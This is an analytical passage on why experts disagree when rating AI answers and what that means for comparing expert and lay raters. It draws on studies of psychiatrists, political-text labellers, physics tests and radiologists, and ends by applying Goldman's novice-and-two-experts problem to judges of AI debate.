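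In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different clinical philosophy. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone and was fairly satisfied if it could not. Expert B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and thought that a safe but cold reply could drive people away. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI system can't see, and so gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

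People's explanations of their own ratings are not always reliable. Wu's participants sometimes praised an AI response they had just rejected. Expert C's explanation is more convincing than most because it fits the scores. Few replies contained the reminder, so a rater who required it would give nearly all of them the same low mark.

The evidence that Expert C was strict in general is weaker. Jafari and colleagues say in one place that 5 is the best score on every factor, and in another that higher scores for harm mean more harm. Expert C gave the highest harm scores of the three experts, averaging above 4.7. If 5 meant the best score, Expert C found the replies the least harmful but also found the most fault with their quality.

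Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common these philosophies are. Only one psychiatrist held each philosophy, so the study can't separate its effect from that person's habits. The researchers also chose psychiatrists with different specialities and theoretical outlooks, which probably increased their disagreement. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so some of the differences could be occasion noise (the same person rating differently at different times). Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say others need to repeat it with more panels.

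Clinical experts sometimes agree more closely about emotional support. In Chi and colleagues' study, two clinically trained annotators had a kappa of 0.80 for how much a reply soothed the user. They were describing what the reply did, whereas the psychiatrists were mostly judging how good it was. This may explain the higher agreement, though the two studies differ in other ways too. Experts in *NewsBench* also agreed most when they only had to say what type of source an answer cited.

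### Texts that divide AI models

Expert agreement can vary as much within one task as it does between tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. The labellers were 13 AI models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers themselves, who were doctoral students. For two of the tasks, they also recruited five specialists with doctorates. One task was to decide whether a text treated climate change as a security issue, and the other whether it concerned fiscal policy. From each of these tasks, the researchers took the ten texts on which the AI models agreed most and the ten on which the models agreed least.

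| Agreement within each group | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| AI models | 99% | 57% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

The specialists agreed 93% of the time on the first set of texts but only 60% of the time on the second, which is not much better than chance. If each text in the second set had one right label, at least a fifth of the specialists' labels would have been wrong. The doctoral students, who had political science training but were not specialists in these subjects, agreed at the same rates. The crowd workers agreed with one another only moderately on both sets, perhaps because they paid less attention. These estimates are imprecise because there were only five specialists and few texts, but the difference between the specialists' two rates is large.

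The texts were political documents, not AI answers. To save money, developers commonly let AI models do the easy labelling and send experts only the cases on which the models disagree. If the pattern holds for AI answers, those are the cases on which experts agree least, so a single expert's label may depend as much on the expert as on the answer.

### Mistakes that checking can settle

Experts sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake. The disagreement should end once they go through the evidence together. For example, if a clinician overlooked the high prothrombin time in the question about clotting factors, a colleague could point it out and she would probably change her answer.

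The clearest recent example comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), for which physics experts contributed 50 unpublished research problems with their own solutions. A typical problem would take a leading specialist up to about a day. The researchers at first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several of them wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they learned that the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors. After the experts corrected these, the model's answer was right in every such case, which brought its final score to 49 out of 50.

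Anyone with the right training could redo the calculation, so nobody had to decide whose opinion counted for more. But the experts rechecked their work only because the model's answer differed from theirs. Before then, a layperson who accepted the model's answers would have been marked wrong for correct answers. The experts' first solutions were therefore not the upper bound on supervision that Bowman and colleagues assume in sandwiching.

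Such mistakes may be common in tests that experts write. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports errors in 86 of the 230 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of specialist knowledge, and in 30 of 50 questions in a test of condensed matter theory. The researchers repaired 29 of those 30 and dropped the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then averaged 87% on the second test, up from 61%, so faults in the test had caused most of its apparent failures.

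Senior fact-checkers also settled some of the disputes in *NewsBench* by reviewing more than 200 claims that specialists had accepted as true but an AI judge had marked false. In 60% of them, the AI judge was right or the claim was open to real doubt. For example, specialists had accepted a claim that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

### Missing information

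Experts may also disagree because they fill in missing facts differently. Expert B described this problem with rating replies to imaginary patients: "I might imagine a different person than you do." A reply that would suit an adult with a supportive family could be dangerous for an isolated teenager, and raters may not be able to tell from the message which of them wrote it.

Borgohain and Mariathas measured how uncertainty affects physician disagreement in 8,526 HealthBench cases for which a separate group of physicians had labelled the type of uncertainty in the user's message. When the message left out important context or was ambiguous, the odds of physicians disagreeing about the reply were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. If physicians would otherwise disagree on 20% of cases, that would raise the figure to about 39%. When the uncertainty was in medical knowledge, physicians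 disagreed no more than usual, possibly because those who know that a question is unsettled agree that a good reply should include that fact.

Adding context would therefore help, but it probably wouldn't remove most of the disagreement. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Other features, such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion, also predicted disagreement poorly.

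Experts sometimes disagree because their instructions are incomplete. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, the three doctoral students labelled whether texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics, and their alpha was only 0.27. They rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, labelled the same texts again and reached 0.64. Other people might gain less from the new instructions, because the students wrote them after seeing the texts. But most of the newer AI models, which had no such advantage, also came closer to the students' labels.

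### Different standards of what is good

Experts who have the same facts can still want different things from an answer. Experts A and C could both see whether a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI, but they disagreed about whether it needed to. No further fact about the reply would have settled that disagreement. The scientists who judged criticisms of research papers may also have understood a flaw in the same way but differed over how much it mattered, since they agreed much less often on how significant a criticism was than on whether it was correct.

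Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped the psychiatrists agree. They argue that one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical view, and that agreement reached under pressure would reflect conformity more than independent judgement. The neutrality ratings in *NewsBench* are a partial counterexample. Political neutrality is at least as disputed as good psychiatric care, yet the experts reached an alpha of 0.72 by following detailed rules that others had written. A rule that every reply must include a statement that it comes from an AI would also make Experts A and C agree on that part of their ratings, but only because the rule's writer had already chosen Expert C's standard.

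Averaging also involves a choice, though a less visible one. When Expert A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and Expert C gives it 2, the average is 3, a score neither of them gave. Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but it would still depend on how many of them held each view. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical approach before they start rating, and that researchers keep that information with the ratings. A developer could then see that a low score came from someone who requires an explicit disclaimer, and decide whether the product should have one.

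## The gap between experts and laypeople where experts disagree

Three psychiatrists can give the same AI reply three different scores, so a layperson who disagrees with one of them may well agree with another. Suppose a study finds that laypeople match experts on such a task about as often as experts match each other. The laypeople may be as good as the experts, or they may be worse and the experts' labels may be too inconsistent to show it. Premise 5 treats expert judgement as a sound standard, so it matters which of these is true.

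### Marking raters against a divided panel

In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) model an expert's verdict as the toss of a biased coin. If a share p of experts backs the majority label for an item, another expert will choose that label with probability p, so her expected accuracy over many such items is also p. Her chance of getting at least 80 of 100 items right is 0.99 when p is 0.9, but about 0.00002 when p is 0.6. Random guessing between two labels has an expected accuracy of 50% in both cases, so the expert's lead over a guesser falls from 40 percentage points to 10 as p falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

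The same thing happens with a layperson who knows something. Suppose she judges half the items as an expert would and flips a coin for the rest. When p is 0.9, her expected accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%. When p is 0.6, it is 55%. Her knowledge relative to the expert's is the same in both cases, but the measured gap shrinks from 20 points to 5.

Small gaps take far more data to detect. For a study with an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies a and b, using a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the number of items each rater must judge is roughly

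n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)².

Distinguishing a rater who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time takes about 59 items per rater, but distinguishing 60% from 55% takes about 1,530. A study with 300 contested items per rater would detect that 5-point difference only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, it would find no significant difference, and a careless reader could conclude that laypeople had matched the experts.

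### The test on chest X-rays

Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had independently marked each image for nine findings, and their majority verdict served as the reference standard. Three other radiologists who read the same images matched the majority 63% of the time on average where the five had split 3–2, and 95% where the five were unanimous. The model predicts 60% and nearly 100%, respectively.

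The weaker raters in this test were AI models, not laypeople. The table shows how often the radiologists and two of the models matched the majority on three of the findings: support devices (such as pacemakers and tubes), an enlarged heart and lung opacity (a cloudy area).

| Finding | Split among the five | X-rays | Three other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
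| Support devices | 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 66% | 63% | 56% |
| Enlarged heart | 5–0 | 162 | 98% | 91% | 90% |
| Lung opacity | 3–2 | 106 | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Lung opacity | 5–0 | 269 | 96% | 89% | 89% |

The results for support devices fit the theory best. The radiologists led Gemini 3 by 26 points on the unanimous images and only 5 on the divided ones. The lead also narrowed for lung opacity, but for an enlarged heart, GPT-5.1 trailed the radiologists by slightly more on the divided images (10 points) than on the unanimous ones (8 points).

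Elangovan and colleagues emphasise a different result, for an enlarged heart, where Gemini 3's F1 score was 2 points below the radiologists' overall but 35 points below on the unanimous images. The 35-point gap is uncertain because all five radiologists found an enlarged heart in only six images. Someone who always answered "no" would have matched the majority on 96% of the unanimous images, more often than either AI model did.

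Elangovan and colleagues also used mammograms and sets of sentence pairs, but had no separate experts to test on them. They simulated an expert by drawing at random from the reference labels, which guaranteed a close match with the theory. Their comparison of AI models is more informative. When four models judged how two sentences relate, the best and worst were 20 points apart on the unanimous items in one set. They were still 11 points apart on 1,599 items where the annotators had split 3–2, so a large test can detect a gap on contested items.

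### A gap that the majority hides

Part of the result arises because the model defines the right answer as the majority label. A radiologist who disagrees with the majority counts as wrong even if a later biopsy proves her right. The model correctly predicts how often experts will match the majority of a divided panel, but it can't show how often they are right.

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, give a formula that separates the two. Suppose each yes-or-no question has a true answer, and the reference label is right with probability g. A rater with accuracy a matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability ag + (1 − a)(1 − g) if their errors are independent. Subtracting one rater's figure from another's gives

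measured gap = (2g − 1) × true gap.

If experts are right 80% of the time and laypeople 60%, the measured gap between them is 18 points when the reference is right 95% of the time, but only 4 points when it is right 60% of the time. Detecting a 4-point gap takes about 2,430 items per rater, compared with about 78 for the true gap of 20 points. If the reference is right half the time, the measured gap disappears. If it is usually wrong, the better rater gets the lower score, as GPT-6 Astra at first did on the physics problems whose official solutions contained errors.

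The formula assumes that the experts being tested don't share errors with the experts who supplied the reference. If both groups trained in the same tradition, the tested experts may match the reference even where it is wrong, which could make the measured gap larger than the true one. A divided panel can have the opposite effect and hide a gap.

### Whether experts must agree to be experts

In 1974 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn took a more radical view, arguing that agreement among experts is a necessary condition for expertise. If so, people who disagree about a task are not experts at it, and there is no gap between experts and laypeople to measure. This is plausible for questions with one right answer, since two people who both know the answer will both give it.

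Experts can disagree often and still know much more than laypeople. Two experts who are each right with probability a, and whose errors are independent, agree on a² + (1 − a)² of yes-or-no questions. If each is right 72% of the time, they agree on only 60%, the same rate as the specialists who labelled the political texts that AI models disagreed about. A layperson who guessed would be right half the time, so the experts can be 22 points more accurate than that layperson and still agree with each other not much more often than chance.

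Data from Kurvers and colleagues support a weaker version of Einhorn's claim. Their study used tasks whose answers later became known, such as diagnoses that follow-up had confirmed. Among 101 radiologists reading mammograms, those who agreed more with their colleagues were more accurate (correlation 0.56). The correlation was 0.83 or 0.84 for dermatologists judging skin lesions, forecasters predicting political events and people judging which of two cities was larger. Good raters agree with each other because they give the same right answers, while poor raters make different mistakes.

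Judging raters by their agreement with each other works only if they are right more often than not, and it failed on cases that most of them got wrong. It also compares people only within a group. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compared whole panels of experts on questions with known outcomes and found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. Agreement can help a developer find the better members of a competent panel, but it can't show that the panel is competent.

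Another reply concerns what expertise is. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. Two people can both meet that definition and disagree about a hard case, but not if they disagree about most of the field's main questions. Goldman also allows for a weaker sense of the word, which covers anyone who knows the existing evidence and what the leading researchers make of it. Two people who disagree that widely would still both be experts in this sense, and a layperson would not.

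### What a lay rating is worth

Experts disagree about AI answers because some have made mistakes, they lack information, or they want different things from an answer. The value of a layperson's rating depends on which of these caused the disagreement.

If experts disagree because some of them are mistaken, there is still a right answer, and a layperson is as likely to miss it as she would be if the experts had agreed. Suppose experts are right 60% of the time on a set of hard yes-or-no questions and laypeople guess. If errors are independent, the majority of five experts is right 68% of the time and the majority of eleven is right 75% of the time, while a majority of laypeople is still right 50% of the time. The gap between experts and laypeople grows from 10 points for individuals to 25 for panels of eleven. Disagreement among these experts is a reason to hire more of them or, better, to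 have them check each other's work, not to replace them with laypeople.

Missing information about the patient affects everyone who rates the answer. Psychiatrists who imagine different patients behind the same message are in effect rating replies to different people. Lay crowdworkers also have to guess, and they know less about what would help the patient they imagine. The sender is also a layperson, but she knows her own age and whom she lives with. Her account of those facts is more reliable than any expert's guess, though it doesn't make her a better judge of the treatment. If the raters had that account, the experts might agree, and the gap between them and other laypeople might then be easy to measure.

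When experts want different things, nobody can calculate a layperson's accuracy without first choosing a standard. A layperson who thinks that every reply must say it comes from an AI agrees with one of the psychiatrists, and her lack of training doesn't make that view worse. But she must also notice whether the reply meets the standard, and lay raters often failed to notice when a reply endorsed the user's version of events. A layperson who approves of such a reply may think the endorsement was right or may have missed it. Her score would be the same either way, so her agreement with an expert who approved of the reply for good reasons may be a coincidence.

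### Choosing a standard for contested tasks

Researchers and developers can set a standard for contested tasks in at least four ways. They can use the majority expert opinion, keep the full range of expert opinions, write one set of rules, or let the people affected decide.

Taking the expert majority gives developers a single label and removes independent mistakes. Developers can also give some experts more weight than others. *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) surveys formal models of group judgement, including some that treat all members equally and others that account for individual expertise. But if the experts want different things, the majority depends on whom the developer happened to hire. Voting also fails when a question is so hard that most of the panel gets it wrong.

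A stricter rule is to collect at least 12 labels for each item and discard the item unless the majority is statistically significant. With 12 labels on a yes-or-no question, at least 10 must agree. About 89% of items pass if 90% of all experts would back one label, but only about 9% pass if 60% would. The rule makes the remaining labels more trustworthy by removing most of the contested items, so a developer learns little about how well anyone rates contested items. Elangovan and colleagues' advice to rely mainly on items where experts agree has the same limitation.

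Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, propose keeping every label for training and testing, which they call "strong perspectivism". In "weak perspectivism", researchers collect many opinions but reduce them to one label. One way to keep every label is to copy an item into the training data once for each label it received. Another is to train the model to predict the proportions, so that an item with a 6–4 split has a target of 60% instead of a plain "yes".

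The argument for keeping raters' disagreements is that they contain information. A model trained on the proportions could warn a doctor that her colleagues would be divided, and minority views would stay in the data. Researchers can also group raters by their labels. Basile and colleagues describe a hate speech experiment in which such groups helped reveal the raters' social backgrounds. Their proposal extends beyond matters of taste. In one study they cite, pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides had a kappa of only 0.25.

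But a 6–4 split may mean that six raters were right and four were careless. Basile and colleagues list separating error from legitimate difference as an unsolved problem. Matching the spread of labels also requires many raters, which is expensive when they are psychiatrists. And it does little to expose ignorance, because laypeople who guess at random will split about 5–5, which is close to 6–4. Elangovan and colleagues likewise argue that matching the spread does not solve the problem they describe.

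A written standard makes the gap between experts and laypeople measurable again. If the rules define exactly when a reply counts as neutral or safe, raters can apply them without agreeing on what neutrality or safety is, as the experts in *NewsBench* did. Anyone can also read the rules and object to them. When a rule is very explicit, the gap may disappear, because the rule already contains the expert knowledge that a rater would otherwise need. For example, a careful layperson can see whether a reply states that it comes from an AI.

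Developers may write rules that are easy to apply but measure the wrong thing. Nakamura and colleagues point out that counting keywords is perfectly repeatable but usually fails to capture the concept researchers care about. They think any rules that are both usable and faithful to their concept will leave some texts ambiguous. If a rule required every reply about suicide to include a telephone number, raters would agree very closely on which replies passed, but a cold reply that drives the user away could pass too.

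Letting the people affected decide makes most sense for questions of preference. Patients live with the consequences of an operation, so they have a strong claim to decide whether an answer about surgery should focus on rare complications or on reassurance. If the aim is to give patients the kind of answer they want, their ratings are the standard, and surgeons who misjudge what patients want will rate answers inaccurately.

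Preferences often depend on beliefs about facts, and patients may lack the relevant facts. A patient may prefer the reassuring answer because she doesn't know how common the complication is, and might change her mind if she did. Patients also disagree with each other, and workers on sites such as Prolific may not resemble the patients who will read the answer. A developer could reduce the problem by having experts remove answers with factual errors and then asking informed patients to choose among the rest. This would work less well for someone in a mental health crisis, whose preference at that moment may be part of what worries a clinician.

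None of the four options suits every contested task, but the cause of the disagreement usually narrows the choice. If experts disagree because some have made mistakes, the majority view is a reasonable standard until someone can check the answer. If they lack information, the developer should supply it or, if that isn't possible, keep the spread of opinion. If they want different things, someone has to choose, either by writing rules or by asking the people affected. Premise 5 is a fair approximation for factual tasks if the experts check their work. It is false for disputes about what a good answer should do, because expertise alone can't settle those.

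### A novice and two experts

Laypeople often have to act while experts still disagree. Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably trust one of two rival experts more than the other when she can't rely on her own opinion of the subject. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each side, the two experts' credentials and other people's assessments of them, any reason either has to be biased, and their past records.

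A judge in an AI debate is in much the same position, especially when developers assign opposite answers to two copies of one model. She has far less evidence than Goldman's novice could have.

| Goldman's source of evidence | What the judge has in a debate between two copies of one model |
|---|---|
| Arguments | Several rounds of claims and replies |
| Agreement of other experts | Nothing, unless she can consult someone else |
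| Credentials and assessments | The same for both debaters |
| Interests and biases | The same, since both are trying to win |
| Past records | The same for both debaters |

The arguments can help her in two ways. First, she can sometimes check a claim and see for herself that it supports the conclusion, as when a debater quotes a story. Goldman calls this direct justification. He thinks it is hard to get, because much of an expert's argument is statements that only another expert could check. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* likewise describes settling the issue for oneself as a very unpromising way to choose between experts, because they know so much more.

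A novice can also use the experts' arguments as indirect evidence of who knows more. In Goldman's example, one expert rebuts every point her rival makes, and the rival never rebuts hers. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but has some reason to think the first expert knows the subject better. This evidence is much weaker in an AI debate because a language model can produce a reply to almost anything. Both debaters are also equally knowledgeable, so any difference between their performances has to come from the strength of the case each was given. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may reflect debating skill more than knowledge, and developers who reward debaters for winning may be training that skill.

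The judge could look for further opinions, but counting them can mislead her. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Learning that a follower agrees with the guru tells the novice nothing new, however reliable the guru is. More generally, if X believes a claim, Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false).

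In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea but disputes the general principle behind Goldman's argument. In an AI debate, the judge would gain little by asking ten more copies of the debaters' model, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli found that even models from different families share many of their errors. A human specialist might make different mistakes, but developers use debate because they can't ask a specialist about every answer.

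Experts' interests can help a layperson judge between them when those interests differ. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In a debate, both sides have the same incentive to win, so the judge has reason to be wary of both but not to prefer either.

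Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. In 2001 only an astronomer could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether she was right. Someone whose predictions keep coming true must know something that other people don't. Novices who have identified a few experts this way can also give some credit to the people those experts train or recommend.

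Developers could give judges this kind of evidence by having different models choose and defend their own answers, and by reporting how often each model had been right on similar questions. A model's record doesn't help judges when the model is arguing for an assigned answer, because the assignment doesn't depend on what the model would have concluded. Records also have to come from questions whose answers outsiders can eventually check, such as whether a program ran or a diagnosis was correct. No later event will show in the same way whether a reply to a distressed user should have put warmth before caution.
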